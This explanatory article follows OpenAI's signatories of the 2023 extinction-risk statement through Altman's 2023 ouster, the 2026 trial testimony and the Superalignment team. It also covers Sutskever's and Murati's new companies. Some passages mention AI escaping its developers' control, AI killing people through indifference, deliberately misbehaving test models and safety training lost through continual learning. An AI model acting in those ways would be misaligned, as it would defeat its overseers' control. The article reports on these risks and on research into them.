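# OpenAI's leaders who signed the 2023 extinction-risk statement, and what followed

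## The 2023 statement and the four OpenAI leaders who signed it

The Statement on AI Risk is a 22-word sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Four signatories led or governed OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: chief executive Sam Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, chief technology officer Mira Murati, and board member Adam D'Angelo. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days. Sutskever and Murati later left to start their own companies, while Altman and D'Angelo stayed.

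### What a signature asserts

The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives two aims. CAIS wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, which it thought was hard when public debate covered so many others. It also wanted to make it common knowledge, among experts and the public, how many experts worried about extinction. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. Hendrycks told him the letter was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had previously kept their worries private.

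The statement is only one sentence long because Hendrycks wanted signatures from people who shared a general concern about powerful AI but disagreed about the specific dangers or the remedies. He told Roose that a list of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, quotes him saying that in longer texts "people might object to small details". He hoped policies would come out of the discussion afterwards.

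Signatories therefore accept only that AI could lead to the death of all humans, that people can lower the chance, and that doing so should be among the world's priorities. The statement gives no date or probability, so people who put the chance anywhere from one in a hundred to one in two could sign it. It also leaves out how AI might kill everyone, what to do about it and who should do it, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out. It doesn't commit signatories to slowing down, so an executive could sign it and keep training larger models without contradicting it.

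The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement itself, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed only that the two dangers belong on the same list of priorities, and they could agree to this while thinking one far more likely than the other.

Two months earlier, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had made a much more specific request. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. In the meantime, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which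 outside experts would audit. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. The signatories quoted this and replied, "That point is now."

Few people at the leading labs signed the letter calling for a pause, and Altman was not one of them. Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023) reports that, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April, he agreed with parts of the letter but complained that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that he also complained that the letter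 ignored other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4, which raised safety issues of their own. The 22-word statement does not call for a pause but, as Meyer observed, it hardly has more nuance.

### The four posts and the board above them

All four names appear in the Wayback Machine's archived copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* from 31 May 2023. Altman is listed as "CEO, OpenAI", Sutskever as "Co-Founder and Chief Scientist, OpenAI", Murati as "CTO, OpenAI" and D'Angelo as "CEO, Quora, and board member, OpenAI". D'Angelo co-founded Quora, a question-and-answer website. The shorter list now on the center's website includes the other three but omits him. John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, two more of OpenAI's co-founders, also signed, as did several of its researchers and policy staff.

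The authority these titles carried depended on OpenAI's unusual structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that the research would need very large sums, so they created a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on what investors could earn (Fortune, 2023). The nonprofit kept control, and investors had none of the oversight they would normally get in return for their capital.

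That left the nonprofit's directors with a great deal of power. *Non-profit motives*, an article published after they had used that power, describes what it included. Directors were required under OpenAI's charter to represent the interests of humanity rather than those of its backers. A majority could add or remove board members. The directors also decided whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide variety of tasks. They could dismiss the chief executive, and they answered only to themselves.

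OpenAI had already listed Altman, Sutskever and D'Angelo as directors when it announced the subsidiary. By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, worked for the company, while D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner of Georgetown University came from outside. Three other directors, Reid Hoffman, Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis, had left earlier that year, Newsday reported.

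The four signatories held different kinds of power at OpenAI. Altman ran the company and had one vote on the board that could fire him. Sutskever led its research and also had a vote. Murati was in charge of the technology, including turning research into products, but she answered to Altman and had no seat on the board. D'Angelo had a board vote but no job at the company. If any of them came to think that OpenAI was handling extinction risk badly, the three directors could act through the board if they found a majority, while Murati could only try to persuade others or resign.

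### What they had said before signing

Altman had the longest public record. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), a blog post written some months before OpenAI existed, he called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that such a machine was more likely to wipe people out through indifference than malice, while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that humans are using. He thought other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology. His suggestions included regular checks on what companies' systems could do, and a rule that beyond a certain point development should happen only on computers cut off from any network.

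Altman could also be flippant about it. In June 2015 he told an interviewer that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, records this remark and a more sober one, that in President Obama's place he would have committed perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

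Altman was much more guarded before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 sentence back to him, suggested that he might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and industry critic testifying beside him, then said that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Invited to respond, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction in his answer, but two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk.

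Altman told the senators that he would form a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and let it take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He later retreated from this position. He also wanted safeguards against models that could copy themselves and escape their developers' control, SecurityWeek reported.

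Six days after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023) published *Governance of Superintelligence*, which discussed how the world should handle superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate their efforts, possibly inside a project set up by major governments. They also wanted an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear power. In a passage quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, they said any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits,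 safety tests and limits on deployment. Their third proposal was technical research on making such systems safe.

They did not propose stopping development. They argued that superintelligence had too much potential benefit, its cost was falling and too many groups were working on it, so preventing it would take something like a "global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. The Decoder quotes their conclusion: "So we have to get it right." Someone who reasons this way can sign the CAIS statement and oppose a pause without contradiction. Halting everyone forever might well require surveillance on that scale, but the March letter had asked a handful of labs to wait six months, so the argument may not apply to it.

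This post is the clearest evidence of Sutskever's views before he signed. In March 2023 he also told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly in its early years, because AI would eventually become powerful enough to make that unwise. In July he began co-leading the company's new Superalignment team, which was to look for ways to control superintelligent systems.

Murati had spoken mostly about regulation and misuse. In a February 2023 interview with Time, she said that bad actors could misuse AI and that it was not too early for regulators to get involved. When the Associated Press asked her about the pause letter in April, she accepted some of the risks in it as valid but doubted that signing a letter was an effective way to build safety mechanisms. A month later she signed the extinction-risk statement, which included no demands on OpenAI. D'Angelo had said little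 in public about extinction risk by May 2023, and his signature is the main evidence that he took it seriously.

### The objections

Many critics saw the statement as advertising, because a company that warns its product could end the world is also telling customers how powerful it is. The columnist Brian Merchant had made this argument about Altman in March, and the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated his point on the day of the statement that, for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI "serves your marketing strategy". The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI's main rival, had already talked openly about existential danger when they first approached investors, and got their money, according to HeraldNet's *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself*. Meyer thought the statement appealed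 to Altman and his peers in large part because it lacked detail, playing up the technology while leaving their future options open. The reporter Natasha Lomas, whom Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted, added that a pause would have risked freezing OpenAI's lead, whereas a call for "risk mitigation" did not.

Other critics suspected a plan to shape the law. The tech writer Alex Kantrowitz called CAIS's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign was connected to executives' calls for regulation. CAIS did not immediately answer the Los Angeles Times' questions about its funding. The newspaper noted that Facebook and other social media companies had similarly asked for rules and then helped to write them. The CAIS statement proposes no rule, so this suspicion has to rest on what Altman had asked of the Senate. Licences do tend to favour incumbents, because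 large companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups can. But Altman's proposals applied only above a threshold of capability, and OpenAI would have been among the first developers to cross it. He was less receptive to rules that other people had drafted. DW reported that he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's planned AI law, then partly took the threat back.

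Hendrycks's account of the signatures conflicts with the charge that they were a bid for publicity. Many people in the field "privately would express concerns about these things", he told Roose, so on his view the statement only made an existing worry public. The archived list gives him some support, since many of the signatories are professors, including philosophers, physicists and lawyers with no AI product to sell. Altman also wrote his 2015 essay before OpenAI, the company it might have promoted, existed. But none of this settles why the executives signed in May 2023. The statement Altman signed required nothing of OpenAI, whereas he had passed over an earlier letter that would have delayed the company's work by six months. Marketing is a poor explanation for why so many people thought the danger was real, though a better one for why company leaders found this text so easy to sign.

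Critics also complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the "real harms" companies were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer system in the Terminator films. An essayist in Undark expected efforts to "mitigate the risk of extinction" to produce only vague white papers and workshops, which would be little compared with the work needed to reverse AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment.

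Hendrycks had anticipated this. In its press release, CAIS called it crucial to address the negative effects that people were already feeling, and he listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks to deal with alongside extinction. He said elsewhere that societies could manage several risks at once. That is true in general, but it does not show that legislators with a few months to spend on AI would divide their time well. Bender's side offered no measurements either to show that concern about extinction drew attention away from present harms. Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who signed the statement, had more reason than most to fear competition for attention. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore warnings about the climate 35 years earlier, and that he still hoped it might deal with one of these dangers in time.

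## The November 2023 removal and return of Sam Altman

Less than six months after the statement appeared, its four OpenAI signatories were divided over who should run the company. On 16 November 2023 Sutskever and D'Angelo, together with Toner and McCauley, signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, as Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). The other two directors were Altman and Brockman, the chairman. By the following Monday both Murati and Sutskever wanted Altman to return.

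### From Friday to Tuesday

The board announced Altman's removal on Friday 17 November. The directors said a "deliberative review process" had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no example (OpenAI, 2023). They praised Murati, who already led research, product and safety. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*.

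Altman learned little more than the public did. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that he later testified the directors had told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and had refused to explain. He warned them that announcing his removal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop.

Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. This account comes from the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records Sutskever's testimony on 1 October 2025 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from nonprofit to business. Sutskever also described a proposal,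 made that Saturday or Sunday, for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had suggested it. The other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost immediately.

Meanwhile the board was negotiating with Altman. He told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree to "a configuration". He said that he and Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's partner and investor Microsoft, had told D'Angelo it would not work. On Sunday the board issued a statement standing by its decision. Murati told Nadella she was not putting her name on it. She had already moved to rehire Altman, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. In the early hours of Monday Altman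 texted Murati to ask whether things looked good or bad, and she answered that they looked "directionally very bad".

Field reports that within days more than 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, where Nadella had offered them jobs under Altman and Brockman. Murati was the first signatory, and one of the letter's complaints was that the board had replaced her as interim chief executive. By early Monday Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, had also signed and now supported his return. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever later said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

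The board agreed to rehire Altman on Tuesday 21 November, and he formally returned on the 29th. Altman named the new directors in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, which contains messages to staff from him and Bret Taylor. The directors were Taylor, a technology executive who became chair; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, leaving D'Angelo as the only director from the old board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Murati became chief technology officer again, Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer, and the new board promised an independent review.

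### Where the case against Altman came from

At first the public knew little beyond the board's phrase about candour. Toner gave some of the reasons for the removal on a podcast in 2024, and the Wall Street Journal reported more in March 2025. The sworn evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, which a jury in Oakland heard in April and May 2026. It shows that Sutskever brought the complaints to the outside directors and had got most of his material from Murati.

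Toner testified by video that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for "at least a year", but that it had not been feasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. A run of departures from the board changed that. He testified in court on 11 May 2026 that he had also discussed a removal with Murati "for a long time", Reuters reported.

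After Sutskever had talked to the outside directors, one or all of them asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. He then wrote a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". When asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

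Most of the complaints the lawyers asked about concerned how Altman managed senior staff. According to the memo, he pitted Murati against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Another complaint was that he neither accepted nor rejected a demand from her brother Dario to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. The memo also said that he told Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and that he engaged in "subtle retaliation" after Murati gave him critical feedback.

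Murati had put such criticism in writing more than a year before the board acted. Field describes a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, in which she complained of "constant panic" about projects and people, and of pressure to do everything quickly. She also asked him to bring his concerns directly to her so that she would not hear them from others.

The memo relied heavily on Murati, which was a serious weakness in its evidence. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from her, and that he had "fully believed" what she told him. For example, the memo alleged that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he never asked Lightcap about it. The memo suggested colleagues whom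 the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever recalled no discussion with the directors about doing so. He called the process "rushed", blamed the board's inexperience, and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

The directors had other grounds. Toner testified that they had also talked to Murati themselves, and that those conversations were a significant factor in the decision. She said that what Murati and Sutskever told them added to worries the directors already had. One of Toner's own worries was that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. According to Robertson and colleagues, she was used to the board being poorly informed, and concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee him. Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, testified that the whole board had objected to the lack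 of notice. Musk's lawyers represented Zilis, so her evidence needs some caution, but on this point it agrees with Toner's.

D'Angelo has apparently given no public account under oath, so this account of his part relies on other people's evidence. He probably asked for the screenshots, he signed the dismissal, and within three days he was looking for a compromise. There may also have been friction over Quora, which launched a chatbot in February 2023 that competed with ChatGPT. Brockman testified that he had favoured removing D'Angelo from the board after the launch, or at least having him step back from some of its business. WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reports that D'Angelo did not immediately respond to its questions about this. Brockman's testimony shows that a conflict of interest was under discussion, but not that it influenced D'Angelo's vote.

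### The safety review

Murati's video deposition, which the jury watched on 6 May 2026, included the most specific evidence that the dispute touched on safety. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviews new models before release. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

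She said she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer. "What Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing," she testified. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, in a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". OpenAI's lawyer identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. But the memo does little to corroborate Murati, because its screenshots on this point came from her and Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. At his deposition, Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and he conceded that he had never really known whether Altman was for or against it. So the story depends mainly on Murati, who was in a good position to know and was speaking under oath.

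If Murati is right, Altman misinformed the executive in charge of safety about whether a check was necessary. The charge is serious even though the check took place, since it happened only because she did not rely on his word. But her evidence does not show that the model was dangerous, or that Altman hid a known danger. She called her criticism of him "completely management related", and wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her. According to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026), she answered "Not always" when asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023.

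Murati nonetheless wanted Altman back, for two reasons. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" after the dismissal, and that the board had not been transparent or followed a process that people could trust. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said that OpenAI would probably have broken up if she had not acted quickly, according to the Chinese-language report *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Someone can consistently think that a chief executive misleads people and that sacking him overnight will wreck the company. Murati also testified that after he returned, Altman kept delaying decisions and telling people what they wanted to hear.

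Toner judged Murati more harshly. She called Murati "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and said that she had shown no interest in telling her team how much her own complaints had contributed to it. Toner said Murati would stay as interim chief executive only if the board could make its decision look legitimate, and did not see that her own support would have made it look so. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner had her own decision to defend, but the text messages support part of her account. While the board was looking to Murati for stability, she was telling Altman that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

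Sutskever gave a similar reason for changing sides. He testified that he signed the staff letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. Musk's lawyer suggested a financial motive and asked whether he had worried about losing his shares in the company, and Sutskever said he had not.

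### Altman's answers and the WilmerHale review

Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he always told the truth, and he replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Molo then confronted him with the testimony of Sutskever, Murati and others. By DW's count, Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials as saying that Altman could not be trusted. Altman said he disagreed with evidence that portrayed him as dishonest. He said of the old board that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". He said he had been very angry and tempted to go to Microsoft, where he could have had an easier life, but had come back because he cared about the mission and the people.

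In December 2023 Taylor and Summers, acting as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the only formal investigation of the dismissal itself. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and not because of concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, or its finances.

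WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement had accurately described its reasons and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. But they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer. The firm also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", meaning that the board was not obliged to dismiss him, although it had the right to. This finding did not establish that he had been candid.

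After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, returned Altman to his seat, and added three new directors. OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and D'Angelo, one of the directors whose decision was under review, was still a member. Zilis testified that she thought the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but had been too far removed to judge the investigation. The criticism of how the board handled the dismissal is fairly well supported, since Sutskever called the process rushed and Murati testified that people could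 not trust it, but the finding about safety is harder to assess from a summary.

### The verdict

The trial did not settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, accused Altman, Brockman and the company of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men from their posts, but his case was about OpenAI's move into business. The 2023 dismissal came up mostly as evidence of Altman's character.

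On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and he had filed in 2024. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported it, accepted it and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, or on whether Altman had lied to his directors or deserved to lose his job.

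### Was it a fight over extinction risk?

Many accounts present the dismissal as a clash between people who feared AI and a chief executive who wanted to sell it quickly. Fortune (2024) described Sutskever as warning that Altman was not paying attention to the risks of AI. Some evidence supports this view. Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and only wanted to keep his "hand" off AGI. Toner's reported willingness to see the company destroyed makes sense only if she thought the mission mattered more than the business.

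But worrying about who controls AGI is different from thinking that a particular system might kill everyone. So far as the reported testimony shows, nobody asked the board to stop training a model or delay a release because of extinction risk. The evidence about safety procedure is mainly Murati's account of the deployment safety board, and her complaint, like the one in the memo, was that Altman had said something false. Similarly, Toner and Zilis objected to ChatGPT's launch because the board had not known about it.

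The evidence about candour and management is much stronger. It includes the board's announcement, the memo, Murati's written complaints from 2022, WilmerHale's findings and Toner's testimony, in which she described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". These sources overlap, because much of the memo came from Murati, but they describe the same complaint. The record suggests that the dispute was over whether the directors and senior executives could believe what Altman told them. The trial may understate the role of safety, since Gonzalez Rogers rebuked Musk's lawyers when they asked to question witnesses about the dangers of AI. But WilmerHale did not face that constraint and reached much the same conclusion.

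Candour still mattered for safety at OpenAI because the outside directors depended on executives to tell them what the company was building and how it was testing it. If they could not trust Altman's reports, they could not know whether OpenAI was being careful. A director could reasonably have voted to dismiss him for that reason without believing that any existing model was dangerous.

The signatories' behaviour fits poorly with the view that extinction risk drove Altman's removal. All four had signed the same statement in May, but they took different sides in November. Of the three who turned against Altman or supplied the case against him, Sutskever had the clearest record of concern about superintelligence, yet he was "very unhappy" about handing OpenAI to Anthropic. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve its mission, but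 that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'".

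## Sutskever and Murati leave OpenAI and start their own companies

Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI within a year of Altman's return. Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and founded a company that keeps its research secret. Murati resigned that September and started a company whose main model anyone can download.

### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, five weeks after the statement appeared, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. According to Fortune (2024), the company warned in the announcement that superintelligence could try to kill or enslave people, and admitted, "We don't have a solution for steering and controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". In AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast episode that month, Leike said the goal was to solve superintelligence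 alignment within four years, by mid-2027.

Developers mostly align chatbots by having people rate their answers. This stops working once a system does things that people cannot check. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human expert, test it thoroughly, and then run it at large scale to work out how to align such systems. To find out whether it could trust this AI, the team would use other AI systems to help people evaluate its work, study what happens inside models, and deliberately train some models to misbehave to see if its tests caught them.

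The team published its best-known result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in December 2023. Collin Burns and colleagues, including Leike and Sutskever, used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising something smarter than they are. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on the weaker model's often mistaken labels performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, far better than the weaker model. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires.

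OpenAI had promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power used to train and run models. The amount was fixed, so it would have become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team received far less than promised. They spoke anonymously, but Leike also complained in public about a shortage of compute. The pledge ran until 2027, so OpenAI could in principle have made up the difference later, but the team no longer existed by the time Fortune published its report.

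### Two resignations in May 2024

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. He wrote that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Brockman and Murati, and that his next project meant a great deal to him personally. In his 2025 deposition, he said he had a big new vision that seemed better suited to a new company. SiliconANGLE gives another reason, a "breakdown in communications" with Altman, in *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). But the article is weak evidence about why Sutskever left, because it also wrongly blames shareholders, rather than the board, for the attempt to oust Altman.

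Leike resigned within hours and was much blunter. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed. The online reference Longterm Wiki quotes him as saying that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team within days of the two resignations and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

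It is unclear how far Sutskever agreed with Leike. Farewell messages are usually polite, and under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Sutskever has never publicly accused OpenAI of neglecting his team, but he designed his next company to avoid the pressure to ship products that Leike had complained about.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

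Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. They said the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and would sell nothing until it had built one. They planned to increase their systems' capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stayed ahead, and to treat safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve together. They said they could "scale in peace" without product launches or revenue targets to distract them. Sutskever told Bloomberg that he meant "safe" in the sense of nuclear safety, as opposed to moderating offensive content.

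SSI raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, with no product and no revenue, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese-language report. Meta tried to buy the company that year. When SSI refused, Meta hired SSI's chief executive, Gross, for its own superintelligence lab, and Sutskever replaced him.

By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure about releasing nothing before superintelligence. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said there was still a good case for staying out of the market, because competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change its plan because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because it was useful for people to see powerful AI in the world. He thought people struggled to imagine such systems from essays about them, and he pointed out that aeroplanes had become safer because engineers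 found failures in use and corrected them. He now put more weight, he said, on releasing AI gradually.

This change undercuts part of the original argument for SSI. If engineers learn to make a technology safe mainly by watching it fail in use, a lab that keeps its system private until it is superintelligent misses much of what it needs to learn. Sutskever didn't abandon the direct route, but he said that even if he took it, he would want to release the system gradually.

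In the interview, Sutskever also gave his fullest public account of how he thinks about making superintelligence safe. He argued that current models generalise far worse than people do, meaning they cope badly with situations unlike those in their training. He suggested that alignment may partly be the same problem, since a machine that has learned human values unreliably could misapply them in a new situation. That would explain why SSI works on capabilities and safety together. He also proposed building an AI that cares about sentient life, and thought limiting the power of the strongest systems would help. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so an AI built this way would not necessarily favour humans. Sutskever conceded that caring about sentient life might not be the best criterion.

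SSI has published no safety method that others could test. In August 2026, 凤凰网 reported that the company had no public research and that its website had long held little more than a short mission statement and a link for job applicants. SiliconANGLE likewise found no notable papers or models. Outsiders therefore have only the founders' word that SSI keeps safety ahead of capabilities.

In July 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, announced an investment in SSI and a deal to supply its new Vera Rubin processors, which would increase SSI's compute roughly tenfold. Nvidia said it had been given a rare look at SSI's secret research and had seen significant milestones. Sutskever told Bloomberg, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the investment at about $5 billion and SSI's total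 funding at $7 billion. Globes expects Nvidia to earn its money back through chip sales. Nvidia's endorsement may show that the research is promising, but Nvidia profits when SSI grows, and it did not report any safety results.

In August there were signs that SSI was about to release its first model. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in the company, said on a podcast that a release was due that month. Then Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in SSI, wrote that he had access to the year's most important new model, without naming it. Rumours connected it with SSI and with a breakthrough in continual learning. According to Globes, a normal model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, stay fixed after training, and whatever a user tells it is lost when the conversation ends. SSI's model would supposedly update its weights as it read.

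Both named sources had invested in the company, and the technical details were guesses. Baker's date passed, and no news outlet appears to have reported a release by early December 2026. If the rumours are right, the model would raise a new safety problem. Developers test a model before release on the assumption that it will stay the same afterwards, and a model that keeps learning could drift from the version they tested. Globes reports that earlier attempts at this kind of learning had made models lose information or their safety training. The experts it consulted estimated that SSI had solved this, but SSI has published nothing to confirm it.

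### Murati and Thinking Machines Lab

Murati announced her resignation on 25 September 2024, saying she wanted to "create the time and space to do my own exploration". Bob McGrew, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, resigned the same day. Altman said the three had decided independently of one another. Murati did not cite safety concerns as her reason for leaving, although in later testimony about 2023 she sharply criticized how Altman had managed people.

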